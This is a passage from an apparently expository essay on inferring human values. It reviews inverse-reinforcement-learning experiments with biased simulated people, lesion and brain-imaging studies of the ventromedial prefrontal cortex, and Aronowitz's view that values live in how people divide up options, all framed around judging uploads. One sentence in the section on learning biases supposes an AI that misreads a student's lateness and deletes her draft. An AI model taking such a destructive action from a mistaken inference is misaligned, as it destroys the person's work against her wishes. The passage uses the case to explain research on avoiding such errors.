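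They represented temptation by hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward *d* days away counts for 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full value. If *k* is 1, $100 today is worth 100 to Alice and $110 tomorrow is worth only 55, so she takes the $100. But $100 in 30 days is worth about 3.23 to her now and $110 in 31 days about 3.44, so a month ahead she plans to wait for the larger sum. She changes her mind as the day approaches, although she cares about money as much as before. Beth has similar tastes but foresees that she would give in to temptation, so she takes a longer route to the cafe to avoid the doughnuts.

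The program computes how probable many combinations of tastes, beliefs, discounting, foresight and carelessness are, given the person's route. In one test, someone chose doughnuts on two trips and the cafe on one. The program computed a 0.59 probability that she preferred the cafe, whereas a version that left out temptation inferred that she preferred doughnuts.

It is hard to say whether this was an improvement, because the diner was imaginary and had no real preference to check. Evans and colleagues instead asked 50 people, and 54 per cent said she preferred the cafe. The reported margin of error of 7 percentage points is wide enough to include an even split, and the usual formula for 50 yes-or-no answers gives about 14. So their answers were about as inconclusive as the program's. Two other experiments support the program more clearly. In one, 120 people who knew that the diner was well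 informed and had gone to the cafe before rated temptation as the best explanation of her route. In the other, 71 people who did not know what she believed wrote their own explanations. They favoured false beliefs and simple preferences over temptation, and the program's three most likely kinds of explanation matched theirs.

The program can also handle cases where different reasons lead to the same choice, as when Ann and Ben both refuse an upload. Suppose someone walks towards the noodle shop, which is closed, and ends up at the cafe. She may love noodles and not have known the shop was closed, or she may have chosen that road to avoid the doughnuts. The program assigns a probability to each explanation.

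Evans and colleagues used people's judgements as their standard because they assumed that people are good at inferring preferences in simple, everyday situations. This assumption is reasonable for familiar choices such as what to have for lunch, but it doesn't provide a standard for unfamiliar cases such as uploads. They said that finding another standard was a priority for later work.

### Learning a person's biases

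Programmers who list the possible biases in advance may leave out the one that matters. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and finishes late because she underestimated the work. An AI that attributed her lateness to a preference for short-term rewards might infer that she enjoys writing late into the night, and delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

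Shah and colleagues tested whether an AI could learn the bias from behaviour. They simulated walkers in mazes of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. One walker was rational. The others discounted hyperbolically (with or without foresight), looked only a few steps ahead, or were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each also had a noisy version, making twelve walkers in total. The AI watched a walker, inferred the rewards and planned the best route for those rewards. Its score was the reward this route actually earned, as a percentage of the maximum.

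Most versions of the AI used a neural network to represent the walker's planner. One version learned the planner from 7,000 mazes in which it knew the true rewards, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. Another, which never saw any true rewards, started by assuming the walker was rational, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. The table also shows how often each version predicted the rational walker's next move after the researchers moved the walls.

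| How the AI models the walker | Score, average of all walkers | Score, rational walker | Moves predicted, rational walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes the walker is rational | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Assumes the walker is noisy but otherwise rational | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Learns the planner from mazes with known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Learns planner and rewards together, starting from a rational planner | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
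| Learns planner and rewards together, with no such start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Assumes the walker is rational, and calculates exactly without a neural network | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming one, but only when the AI had known rewards or a rational planner to start from. Without either, it earned almost nothing, as expected from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

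The version that earned almost nothing was also the best at predicting moves. The exact version inferred the rational walker's rewards almost perfectly but was the worst at predicting moves, probably in part because several moves are often equally good. An AI can therefore predict someone's actions well without knowing what she wants, and the reverse is also possible. The same caution applies to tests of how well language models predict human judgement.

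A neural network only approximates planning, and with the rational walker this lowered the score by about 10 points compared with exact calculation. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. But the exact version's overall average was well below that of the learned planners, because it did badly with some of the noisy walkers. It scored only 8.7 per cent with one who was rational apart from noise.

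The exact version did surprisingly well with the biased walkers who were not noisy, scoring between 87.5 and 98.9 per cent even though its assumption about them was wrong. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming rationality can work because a biased walker often still reaches the best square, and an AI that sees where she stops can go straight there. With uploads, however, there is no record of what people conclude after thinking a question through.

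The learned planners also depend on the strong assumption that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. Shah and colleagues think people probably have different biases in different tasks. Someone who is overconfident about deadlines might not be overconfident about whether a copy of her would be conscious.

### Mistakes that reveal what someone wants

Some mistakes make a person's values easier to infer. Suppose a driver has to merge between two cars. If she plans well ahead, she merges the same way however much she likes speed. But if she looks only a moment ahead, she swerves off the road to overtake when she likes speed enough, so her driving reveals how much she likes it.

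Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated such drivers in *Human irrationality*. The AI had to identify the driver's reward function from four possibilities. Watching a driver who planned seven steps ahead gave it 0.3 per cent of the information it needed, compared with 50 per cent for a driver who planned three steps ahead. The researchers also tested eight biases in small random decision problems, and seven of them, at some strength, made the rewards easier to infer than rational behaviour did.

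This helps only if the AI allows for the bias. If it assumed noise, its conclusions could be worse than its guesses before it observed her. In many cases, though, the AI needed to know only the type of bias, not its strength. Even an AI that used the wrong formula for short-sightedness did better than one that assumed noise. This is mildly encouraging for Wentworth, because it suggests that a rough model of how people go wrong can be good enough.

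The experiments used simulated people because researchers in this field can't measure accuracy without knowing a person's true reward function. They could ask volunteers to report theirs, but they would then need to know how the volunteers' biases affected the reports, which is part of what they are trying to find out. In a simulation, researchers write the reward function themselves, so a score such as 89.5 per cent measures how well an AI recovers numbers they chose.

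### People who are still making up their minds

Someone who has just heard of uploads is still working out what she thinks of them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* deals with people in this position and gives the example of a film viewer who tries various genres before she finds that she likes thrillers.

The paper first assumes only that the viewer has no regret in the long run, meaning that on average she enjoys herself as much as if she had always picked her best option. On this assumption, an AI can learn which option she likes best but has no guarantee of learning how much she values the others. To prove this, suppose she watches only thrillers. She may like thrillers and dislike everything else, or she may like all genres equally. She has no regret and behaves the same way in both cases.

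An AI can learn more if the viewer becomes Boltzmann-rational over time, because she still makes occasional mistakes. If she eventually chooses thrillers 73 per cent of the time and comedies 27 per cent, the difference in value between them is ln(73/27)/β, where β is how sensitive her choices are to value. If β is 1, a thriller is worth about 1 unit more to her than a comedy. As with the drivers, the AI learns from the choices that a perfectly rational person would never make.

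These results are theorems and use no human data. They assume that the viewer gets a reward after each choice, but someone deciding whether to become an upload cannot learn from repeated trials first. The paper also leaves open how to infer rewards that would still lead to the right behaviour in a different environment, which unfamiliar cases require.

### What a person notices

People often plan with a simplified picture of their situation. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) calls such a picture a construal. If a pedestrian waits in a bike lane because she has not noticed it, an observer who assumes she has noticed it might infer that she wants a bicycle to hit her.

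In Rane and colleagues' main example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only by walking through an unlocked building. She thinks the building is locked, so she goes to the restaurant. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that she knows the way and infers that she prefers fast food. Rane and colleagues' method looks for the combination of preference and construal that best explains her route.

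Rane and colleagues tested the joint method with simulated people in three mazes made of solid blocks, some of which had notches that a person could walk through. In the hardest test, a person preferred a pink goal but did not realise that she could walk through notches. She reached the pink goal in one maze, where she did not need a notch, and settled for a yellow one in the other two. The standard method gave a high probability that she preferred yellow, while the joint method correctly inferred that she preferred pink. The two methods did equally well when the simulated people understood notches. The researchers then showed the same routes to 100 volunteers, whose inferences about the goals were much closer to the joint method's than to the standard method's.

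The joint method succeeded because one maze made it possible to distinguish what the person wanted from what she had noticed. Ann's and Ben's refusals don't allow that distinction, so an AI that modelled their beliefs would still need more evidence.

Rane and colleagues also calculate how much an AI could lose by ignoring construals. The gap in performance on the true task is at most

γ|*R*|max / (1 − γ)² × mismatch.

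Here γ is how much each later step counts compared with the one before, |*R*|max is the size of the largest reward, and the mismatch measures how far the person's expectations about the results of her actions differ from the truth. Suppose rewards lie between −10 and 10 and γ is 0.9, so total rewards range from −100 to 100. If the person moves one percentage point of probability from one outcome to another, the mismatch is 0.02 and the gap can be as large as 18. If γ is 0.99, totals range from −1,000 to 1,000, and the same mismatch allows a gap of up to 1,980, nearly the whole range. As in Skalse and Abate's results, a small error about what someone expects can matter a great deal when she plans far ahead.

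In the mazes, the AI had to consider only two construals, because each person either understood notches or did not. It also had an objective description of the maze, in which the notches were passable. Once it knew that Alice preferred the bakery, it could tell her about the unlocked building. Nobody has such a description of uploads. One person may think of an upload as a recording and another may think of it as a patient, even if both have noticed every agreed fact.

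*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that people and machines must align their concepts before they can attempt to align their values. Robert Miles, by contrast, argued that an AI needs to know people's values to extend those people's concepts to strange cases. If both are right, an AI cannot finish learning either concepts or values first, which is a reason to infer them together. The maze experiment does this, but only for a concept whose boundary doesn't depend on what anyone values.

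### Learning values from similarity

An AI might be able to learn only which things people regard as similar, without modelling their reasoning. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested this with a bandit task, in which an agent repeatedly chooses from several options and learns from the reward it gets. They collected human ratings of short descriptions of actions. In each of 1,000 rounds, the agent saw ten actions drawn at random from a set of 50, chose one and received that action's rating, with slight noise added, as its reward. They recorded the average rating of the chosen actions and how many bad actions the agent chose while learning.

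The agent used a fixed table of similarities between actions, which came from a language model in some runs. Wynn and colleagues measured representational alignment as the correlation between the agent's similarity scores and people's across all pairs of actions. Agents with higher alignment learned faster, chose fewer harmful actions and did better on actions they had not seen during training. Wynn and colleagues describe the correlation between alignment and performance as strong, and found the pattern for ten aspects of human values, including honesty and fairness. Language models with human-like similarity scores may also be better in other ways, so the correlation alone does not show that alignment caused the better performance.

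Their theoretical argument explains why it could be. Suppose an agent has learned that stealing sweets rates −1 and stealing a wallet rates −2, and gives these two acts a similarity of 0.5. If a new act, taking a neighbour's bicycle, has the same similarity *s* to both, the agent predicts a rating of

*s* × (−1 − 2) / (1 + 0.5) = −2*s*.

People might put *s* at 0.8, which gives a prediction of −1.6. An agent that put *s* at 0.2 would predict −0.4 and regard taking the bicycle as almost harmless. Wynn and colleagues show that mistakes about how similar a new action is to the old ones do more damage than equally large mistakes about how similar the old ones are to each other.

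For uploads, the answer then depends almost entirely on similarity. Suppose an agent has learned that deleting an ordinary program rates 0 and killing a person rates −3, and treats these two acts as unrelated. The same theory predicts that deleting an upload rates −3 multiplied by its similarity to killing a person, which is −2.7 if the similarity is 0.9 and −0.3 if it is 0.1. The agent could ask people how similar the two acts are, but many would have to think about consciousness and identity before they could give a number they would stand by.

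Similarity judgements may also reflect people's values. People may group stealing sweets with stealing a wallet partly because they disapprove of both. The dying man who hopes to become an upload would probably give a higher similarity rating than his brother, who fears for his job. So the bandit task shows that an agent doesn't need a model of human reasoning when people can readily say what a new case is like.

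### Inferring other people's motives

*Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025) tested an explicit model of value inference on people. Participants played dictator games, in which one player chooses between two ways of paying herself and a passive partner. Other participants predicted her choice, saw what she did and made a new prediction in the next game.

One choice can have several motives. Suppose a player could take 5 and leave her partner 1, but instead takes 4 and leaves 4. She may care about her partner's payoff, or she may dislike being ahead. Suppose she then chooses between an equal split of 3 each and an unequal split that gives her 2 and her partner 5. If she gives her own payoff a weight of 0.9 and her partner's 0.5, the equal split is worth 4.2 to her and the unequal one 4.3, so she chooses the unequal split. If she gives her partner's payoff a weight of only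 0.1 but dislikes being ahead, the equal split is worth 3.0 and the unequal one 2.3, so she chooses the equal split. Stanley and colleagues drew all payoffs at random from the numbers 1 to 5, partly to make motives like these distinguishable.

The researchers compared models of how participants learned about each other. The best was a Bayesian model, in which a participant considers a range of possible weights for the other player's motives and updates their probabilities after each choice. It matched participants' predictions better than non-Bayesian alternatives and over 15,000 models that sorted people into fixed types. This was true both when participants predicted each other and when they predicted artificial players whose motives the researchers had set.

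This is evidence about how people infer values, not about which method would infer them most accurately. The participants initially expected other players to dislike being behind more than being ahead, but the players' choices showed the opposite. An AI that modelled people the way they model one another would start with the same mistake, though it could correct it after enough games.

The players also saw every payoff, so the model did not have to represent false beliefs about the options. Stanley and colleagues deliberately left out reputation, reciprocity and social norms. Each new game was a new combination of four numbers between 1 and 5, and predicting choices in it required no new idea of what a payoff or a partner is.

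De Font-Reaulx argues that inverse reinforcement learning loses the hierarchical structure of a person's values when it uses a single measure of how much she likes each outcome. This objection bears on all these experiments. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep some of that structure. Their method learns a separate score for how well an action serves each value, and then how heavily each person weighs the values. They test it in two simulations, one about firefighters and one about drivers choosing routes. In the driving simulation, the values are correlated, which makes the weights harder to infer. If the fastest road were always also the safest, we could not tell from a driver's route whether she cared about speed or safety. The method also combines the values in a weighted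 sum, which does not record that someone wants one thing for the sake of another.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' method starts from a list of the relevant values. The other programs that infer motives or beliefs from choices also start from possibilities their designers wrote down, such as whether a shop is open or whether a player dislikes being ahead. A longer list would cover more cases, but someone would still have to think of the right entry. Cara was happy to give up her body but hated the idea of someone else having all her memories. Such a program would infer that she had chosen carelessly or cared about something that was on its list.

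## What brain damage and brain imaging show about separate valuation

The programs in these experiments keep a person's values separate from her beliefs and biases because their designers wrote them that way. Nobody designed the brain, so it may have no such division. Neuroscientists can look for one by studying people with brain damage. If valuing is separate from reasoning, some injuries should change what a person cares about but leave her reasoning intact, and others should do the reverse. Finding only one of these patterns would prove little, because the impaired ability might simply be the harder one. For example, a tired driver may park badly but still know the way home because parking is harder, even if both tasks use the same part of the brain.

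Even both patterns together would directly support only the first of three claims about separation. The tissue claim is that valuing takes place in its own part of the brain. The algorithm claim is that valuing follows its own procedure, wherever it takes place. The interface claim is that this procedure would accept a description in terms the human brain doesn't use. The first claim could be true without the second, since two parts of the brain could follow the same procedure, and the second without the third, since a separate procedure for valuing might accept only the brain's own terms. Wentworth's proposal needs the algorithm and interface claims but not the tissue claim, since a computer program can have separate parts that all run on one chip.

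### Patients who reason well and choose badly

Most of the evidence concerns the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), a region low in the middle of the front of the brain, above the eyes. Schneider and Koenigs (2017), in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, recount the case of EVR, first described by Eslinger and Damasio in 1985. EVR had been prudent and responsible until surgery for a brain tumour at 35 damaged this region on both sides. Afterwards he was too unreliable to keep a job, he went bankrupt in an ill-advised business, his marriage ended and he moved in with his parents. Yet he did as well as other people, or better, on nearly all the standard tests of language, intelligence, attention and executive function (roughly, planning, switching between tasks and holding back wrong responses). In 1991 Saver and Damasio reported that he could still draw on social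 knowledge normally.

By Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, EVR's behaviour fits a changed reward function and also fits a changed planner. He may have wanted a steady job and a lasting marriage as much as ever but become worse at working out how to get them. Schneider and Koenigs review several findings that suggest the planner changed. When researchers asked vmPFC patients how they would deal with an angry friend at a party or a restaurant bill they couldn't pay, the patients thought of fewer workable solutions than other people did. Someone who can't think of an alternative to a bad business deal may accept it even if he likes it no more than his friends do. When asked to imagine their future, the patients also described events closer to the present. In one experiment they discounted delayed rewards more steeply, although an earlier study by Fellows and Farah had found no such effect.

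Researchers invented the Iowa Gambling Task to study such patients. A player picks cards from four decks. Two decks make money in the long run and two lose it, but the running totals are too complicated to keep in mind. Healthy players gradually move to the good decks, and they start to sweat slightly before reaching for a bad one. Patients with vmPFC damage keep picking from the bad decks and don't show this reaction.

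People with damage higher up and further out, in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, sometimes do badly too, apparently because their executive function suffers. In 2012 Gläscher and colleagues compared the location of damage in 344 patients with their test results. Poor gambling was most strongly associated with vmPFC damage, and poor executive function with damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex, which is further back along the midline. This comes closest to the two-way pattern that the tissue claim predicts. But the players all wanted to win money and differed in how well they learned which decks would provide it, so the result is only weak evidence about how damage affects what a person cares about for its own sake.

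Simple preferences test valuation more directly because they need hardly any learning or planning. Fellows and Farah asked vmPFC patients to choose between pairs of foods, colours or famous people, and their choices were less consistent than other people's. In another experiment, patients more often made circular choices, such as apples over pears, pears over plums and plums over apples. Patients in a third experiment kept choosing a food after eating their fill of it. These results suggest that the vmPFC helps track what things are currently worth to a person. They don't show that damage gives people different values, since circular choices don't express any stable ranking. A later study also found consistent ratings and choices in such patients.

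People may use different parts of the brain to value objects and actions. Camille and colleagues found that patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, which overlaps the vmPFC, had trouble learning which deck of cards paid better but could learn which hand movement did. Patients with anterior cingulate damage showed the opposite pattern. This is good evidence that the two kinds of learning depend on different regions, but those regions could still follow the same procedure.

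### Harming one person to save several

Moral dilemmas come closer to the visitor's question, because a person has to judge what is acceptable in a case she has never faced. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) gave 50 scenarios to six patients with vmPFC damage on both sides, twelve people with damage elsewhere in the brain and twelve healthy people. After each scenario, participants said whether they would take a particular action to achieve a particular goal. The moral scenarios were either personal, with an action that people found emotionally upsetting, or impersonal. The researchers called a personal scenario low-conflict if nearly everyone in the two comparison groups gave the same answer.

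| Scenarios | Number | Example | How the vmPFC patients answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not moral | 18 | – | No significant difference from either group |
| Moral, impersonal | 11 | Turning a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one | No significant difference from either group |
| Moral, personal, low-conflict | 8 | Abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it | Always "no", like nearly everyone else |
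| Moral, personal, high-conflict | 13 | Smothering a baby to save a number of people | Odds of "yes" 4.7 times those of healthy people and 5.4 times those of people with other damage |

The patients' odds of saying yes to a high-conflict scenario were 4.7 times those of healthy people, so if a healthy person would say yes to half of these scenarios, a patient would say yes to about 82 per cent. The patients as a group were more willing to act than either comparison group in all 13 scenarios. But there were only six patients, and their difference from healthy people was barely statistically significant.

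A neuropsychologist who did not know what the study was meant to test judged that all six patients had severely or moderately reduced empathy. Their IQs ranged from 84 to 143. Their reasoning was only roughly "intact", however, since two patients had memory scores below the normal range and another scored outside it on two tests of executive function.

All the patients refused to abandon a baby in the low-conflict scenario, which suggests that revulsion isn't the only thing that stops people from doing it. Healthy volunteers rated the actions in the low-conflict and high-conflict personal scenarios as about equally upsetting, so if revulsion alone stopped people, patients who had lost much of it should have been readier to abandon the baby. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients still knew the rules "don't harm people" and "save as many as you can". Both rules forbid abandoning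 a baby for convenience. They conflict when smothering a baby would save several people, and most of us would then be guided partly by our feelings. On this view, people reach moral verdicts by at least two routes, and the damage weakened one of them. An AI that copied only what the vmPFC does would lack the other route. People might be unable to fall back on a rule when judging cases about uploads, because there is no familiar rule about pausing one.

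Other evidence suggests that the vmPFC helps people acquire values they can later apply without it. Schneider and Koenigs describe a study that gave the same kind of dilemmas to people whose vmPFC damage dated from infancy or early childhood. They approved of worse acts than patients injured as adults did, including blatantly selfish violence. Adults who lose the region seem to keep much of what they learned with its help. So at least some of their values, or the knowledge they need to act on them, must be stored elsewhere, unless the early damage disturbed the other group's development in some broader way.

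Two other studies, one by a separate research group, also found that vmPFC patients are more willing to accept harming one person to save others. One study covered by the systematic review *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases* compared 13 people with frontotemporal dementia, which destroys tissue in the front of the brain, with 19 healthy people. The people with dementia gave more utilitarian answers (favouring the greater number), and these answers were associated with a loss of grey matter in the vmPFC. But this happened in low-conflict dilemmas, where the six vmPFC patients had answered like everyone else. Dementia damages more of the brain than removing a tumour does, which may explain the difference.

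Critics argue in *Methodological Issues in the Neuroscience of Moral Judgement* that many of the dilemmas were badly suited to the dispute between utilitarians and their opponents. In 2008 Koenigs and colleagues reanalysed their data using only the dilemmas that met these critics' standards, and the effect remained. The critics' other objection is harder to answer. A patient's repeated choice to save the greater number does not show that she believes utilitarianism, because people can give the same verdict for different reasons. The case of Ann and Ben, who both refused an upload, raised the same problem.

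It is also unclear what the damage impaired. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Patients with vmPFC damage reject more unfair offers than other people do. This looks like too much emotion, although their answers to the dilemmas look like too little. *The role of social cognition in decision making* (2008) concludes that a simple account based on altered emotional responsiveness is inadequate, and notes that the game involved real money while the dilemmas were hypothetical. In a later experiment, patients' tendency to reject unfair offers weakened when the money was more visible and immediate. They may have rejected offers because they undervalued money they would receive later, rather than because they lost their temper.

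### Working for somebody else

A larger experiment used real effort and money instead of hypothetical questions. In *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*, Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues (2024) compared 25 people with vmPFC damage, 15 with damage elsewhere in the brain and 40 healthy people. On each trial, a participant could rest for one credit or squeeze a handle at 30 to 70 per cent of her full strength for two to ten credits. The credits earned money, which went to her on half the trials and to a stranger she had met, but whose identity she didn't know, on the other half.

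The vmPFC patients worked as willingly for themselves as the other groups did. When the stranger would benefit, their odds of choosing to work were a third of the healthy group's and about a quarter of the odds for the group with other brain damage. They earned about 27 per cent less for the stranger than healthy people did. The groups did not differ in overall cognitive ability or apathy, and the patients evidently understood the task, since they did it well enough when they kept the money.

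This is the strongest result here in favour of separation. The damage seems to have reduced the weight that patients gave to another person's reward and left their other abilities alone, except that effort also made less difference to their choices. Healthy people accepted 92 per cent of the easiest offers and 64 per cent of the hardest, while the patients accepted 81 and 63 per cent. Damage near the midline of the vmPFC was associated with less willingness to help the stranger, while damage further out was associated with more willingness than in patients whose injuries were elsewhere. So if the brain has a value component, it isn't the whole vmPFC. Gueguen, Cutler and colleagues report in *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others* (2025) that such damage also interferes with learning how to benefit another person.

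### Reading minds, remembering and imagining

The patients may have helped the stranger less because they cared less about her, or because they found it harder to picture her being pleased, which would be a fault in the world-model. Other research makes the second explanation plausible. In *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (2005), 20 patients with damage in this region did worse than healthy people at interpreting nonverbal expressions of emotion, while nine with dorsolateral damage did not. So the social knowledge that such patients keep is knowledge of rules, and they may misread the person in front of them. Part of the problem is where they direct their attention. Schneider and Koenigs describe one experiment in which vmPFC patients looked less at the eyes when judging faces, and another in which they read emotions better after researchers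 told them to look there.

Damage to the vmPFC also changes how people use what they know about someone's intentions. Suppose a woman stirs what she believes is poison into her sister's tea, but it turns out to be sugar. Most people condemn her. Young and colleagues found in 2010 that patients with vmPFC damage rated failed attempts like this as more permissible than other people did, and a second research group reported a similar result. According to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of such work, patients also judge accidental harm abnormally, because they go mainly by the outcome. If an AI used a separate component to predict a person's verdict on this woman, that component would need to represent what she believed as well as how good or bad the outcome was.

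Patients with vmPFC damage have problems that seem unrelated to value. Some confabulate, which means they report false memories without intending to deceive. In one experiment, patients with a history of confabulation sorted words by whether they related to going to bed, then sorted the same words by whether they related to visiting the doctor. In the second round, they tended to include words that belonged with going to bed. The task requires a person to know which situation she is in and what belongs to it, but not to judge anything as good or bad. Schneider and Koenigs raise the possibility that the region's social, emotional and valuing functions are all cases of a broader function, which brings together concepts and knowledge of familiar kinds of situation. If they are right, the algorithm claim is hard to defend, because valuing would be one use of a procedure that the brain also uses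 to understand situations.

The evidence does not require that conclusion. The vmPFC has no clear natural borders, and tumours, strokes and burst blood vessels can damage nearby areas too, so a patient may lose two abilities that depend on different areas. This has led to some conflicting results. One study found that vmPFC patients felt less regret after losing a gamble, while another found normal regret. In the first study, the damage had spread into the neighbouring lateral orbitofrontal cortex, and the second study attributed the loss of regret to damage in that area.

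Damage to the hippocampus, which people need for forming memories and imagining scenes, can also change moral verdicts, even though it is a long way from the vmPFC. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) gave moral dilemmas to patients whose hippocampus was damaged on both sides. These patients approved of sacrificing one person to save others less often than healthy people did, the opposite of the vmPFC pattern, and their skin responses showed that the dilemmas upset them more. They may have had the same values as everyone else but pictured the scenes differently. An AI predicting their verdicts would then have to model both how they imagine a case and how they value it. This fits Byrnes's view that people decide what to care about partly by imagining it.

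Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis about the vmPFC is more encouraging for Wentworth. It holds that the region connects the thought of an outcome to a bodily emotional reaction, and that it is less important for reactions to things that are actually present, such as a sudden loss of money. A person who considers the visitor's request can react only to the thought of an upload. If the hypothesis is correct, the vmPFC would be where that thought produces pity or fails to, which is roughly the job of a value component. But the hypothesis does not explain the patients' memory problems, or why they are often more irritable than before the damage.

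### What brain scans add

Brain scans of healthy people show which areas are active while they judge or choose. *Economic and social values in the brain* reviews studies in which a fair division of money activated the ventral striatum and the vmPFC, which also respond to ordinary rewards. Punishing someone who had proposed an unfair split also activated the vmPFC, even when it cost the punisher money. Another review, *How does morality work in the brain?*, cites Shenhav and Greene (2010) as evidence that the orbitofrontal cortex represents reward and punishment, and lists other studies in which moral statements or pictures activated this area.

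These findings count against a special component for moral values, because moral judgement seems to use the same valuing system as money. They are compatible with a value component in Wentworth's sense and may even favour one, since a single system that can weigh food, money and fairness against one another seems like something an AI could usefully query. Shenhav and Greene later proposed that the vmPFC combines different considerations into an overall moral judgement. Hu and Jiang (2014) wrote in *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment* that the region's precise function was still unclear.

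But moral judgements do not come from valuation areas alone. *Neural Correlates of Moral Judgment in Dilemma Versus Non‐Dilemma Contexts* combines the results of many imaging studies. Moral tasks with and without dilemmas both activated the vmPFC, the orbitofrontal cortex and the temporoparietal junction, an area towards the back of the brain that psychologists associate with working out what other people believe. The temporoparietal junction was more active in dilemmas, and parts of the vmPFC and orbitofrontal cortex were more active in the other tasks. So answers to harder moral questions, such as the visitor's, may depend more on areas outside the valuation system.

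Scans are weaker evidence of causes than lesion studies because, as Koenigs and colleagues point out, activity in an area linked to emotion could be a result of the judgement rather than its cause. Two tasks can also activate the same area without using the same algorithm, since a scanner measures the combined activity of many cells. Experimenters can get closer to causes in healthy people by changing something and seeing whether their verdicts change. *The Causal Role of Right Frontopolar Cortex in Moral Judgment* mentions a finding that people give more utilitarian answers to dilemmas after being put in a good mood. An AI that queried an exact copy of someone's value component would therefore have to choose a mood for the copy, since mood could affect its answers.

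None of these experiments tests the interface claim. In each, a person read a story, looked at a face or saw an offer of money, and their own brain turned it into whatever signals the vmPFC receives. A copy of the region would need signals of the same kind. Human valuation can handle money and commercial brands, which evolution cannot have prepared it for. This is mildly encouraging, but people have to learn what money is before they can value it, and they learn it using human concepts.

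### Values in the way a person divides up her options

The philosopher Sara Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, gives a reason to doubt the interface claim. She imagines a woman, Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Masha no longer believes it matters whether she mixes meat and dairy. But when she plans her lunch, she still asks "meat or dairy?", which can lead to a different lunch than asking "spicy or not?" would. Aronowitz argues that Masha still partly values her old way of life, because it still shapes how she divides up her options.

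Aronowitz thinks that some of a person's values are in how they divide the world into situations and options, not only in the rewards their brain assigns. In reinforcement learning, a common model of how brains and machines learn from experience, this division is called a state space, and a learner needs one as well as rewards. A reward is only a number that arrives at a certain time. It doesn't describe the world, so in principle it could be attached to any description. If human values were only rewards, an AI could read off the numbers and use them with its own, better concepts.

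She first considers a machine for which this isn't so. An engineer who builds a robot to get out of hedge mazes can choose the state space that makes the robot most successful. The value of a way *c* of dividing up the world is

VOR(*c*) = *U*(π*c*) − *C*(*c*),

where *U*(π*c*) is how well the best plan made with that division turns out, and *C*(*c*) is the cost of thinking in that way. Suppose a rough floor plan of the maze leads to a route worth 8 and costs 1 to use, while a detailed model leads to a route worth 9 and costs 4. The floor plan is better, by 7 to 5. A robot that trims the hedges would need to represent their height, which the other robot can ignore. You could guess each robot's goal from its state space, but the state space would tell you nothing about the goal that the rewards didn't already settle.

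Aronowitz then argues that people are different:

1. If a person's state space merely reflected her present rewards, anyone who knew the rewards and her circumstances could work it out.
2. But people's ways of dividing up the world have other sources. Nearly everyone marks a break when an event moves from indoors to outdoors. In one experiment, French speakers watching a video tended to mark a new event when someone changed direction, and German speakers did not. Masha's division comes from her past.
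3. These sources affect what people choose in ways that make sense, so the state space contains information about a person's values that her present rewards don't.
4. The best explanation is that the state space is part of what it is for her to value things.

The evidence for the second step is good, but the later steps don't follow directly from it. French and German speakers differ in perception, and it is hard to see what either group values more as a result. Masha is the important case, but Aronowitz says she knows of no attempt to test whether people's past values survive in this way. She infers that they do from two facts about memory: people remember events in the pieces they divided them into, and old memories don't always change when new information arrives. Someone could accept both facts and reply that Masha merely has an old habit.

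In her example, Hamza loves birds and is choosing windows. He divides them into single- and double-glazed, although a visible coating does far more than double glazing to stop birds flying into the glass. Suppose single-glazed windows kill 10 birds a year without a coating and 2 with one, and double-glazed windows kill 9 and 1. If the shop has equal numbers of each kind, Hamza compares an average of 6 with an average of 5 and asks for double glazing. He may well get uncoated windows, which kill 9. If he had asked about coatings, he would have compared an average of 9.5 without a coating with 1.5 with one. Wentworth would want the AI to divide up the windows properly and apply Hamza's love of birds, and Hamza would probably be glad that it did.

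Aronowitz regards Hamza as ambivalent about birds if he consistently fails to think in terms that matter to them. He could resolve this by changing how he categorizes things, by caring less about birds, or by doing some of both. She does not claim that everyone will share her intuitions about such cases. But if she is right, an AI that replaces a person's categories with more accurate ones corrects their picture of the facts and may also take sides between two things they value. Robert Miles argues that values affect how people extend their concepts. Aronowitz's view goes further, because on her account the way a person categorizes cases is itself part of their values.

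When someone like Masha who gave up her religion years ago hears about uploads, she may first ask herself whether an upload can die, because that is how she learned to tell persons from things. An AI that described the upload to her value component as a set of functions running on a computer would never raise that question. To serve her well, the AI would have to judge whether the question is left over from beliefs she has rejected or is something she still cares about, and she may not know herself.

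## What people think about uploads, and how they decide

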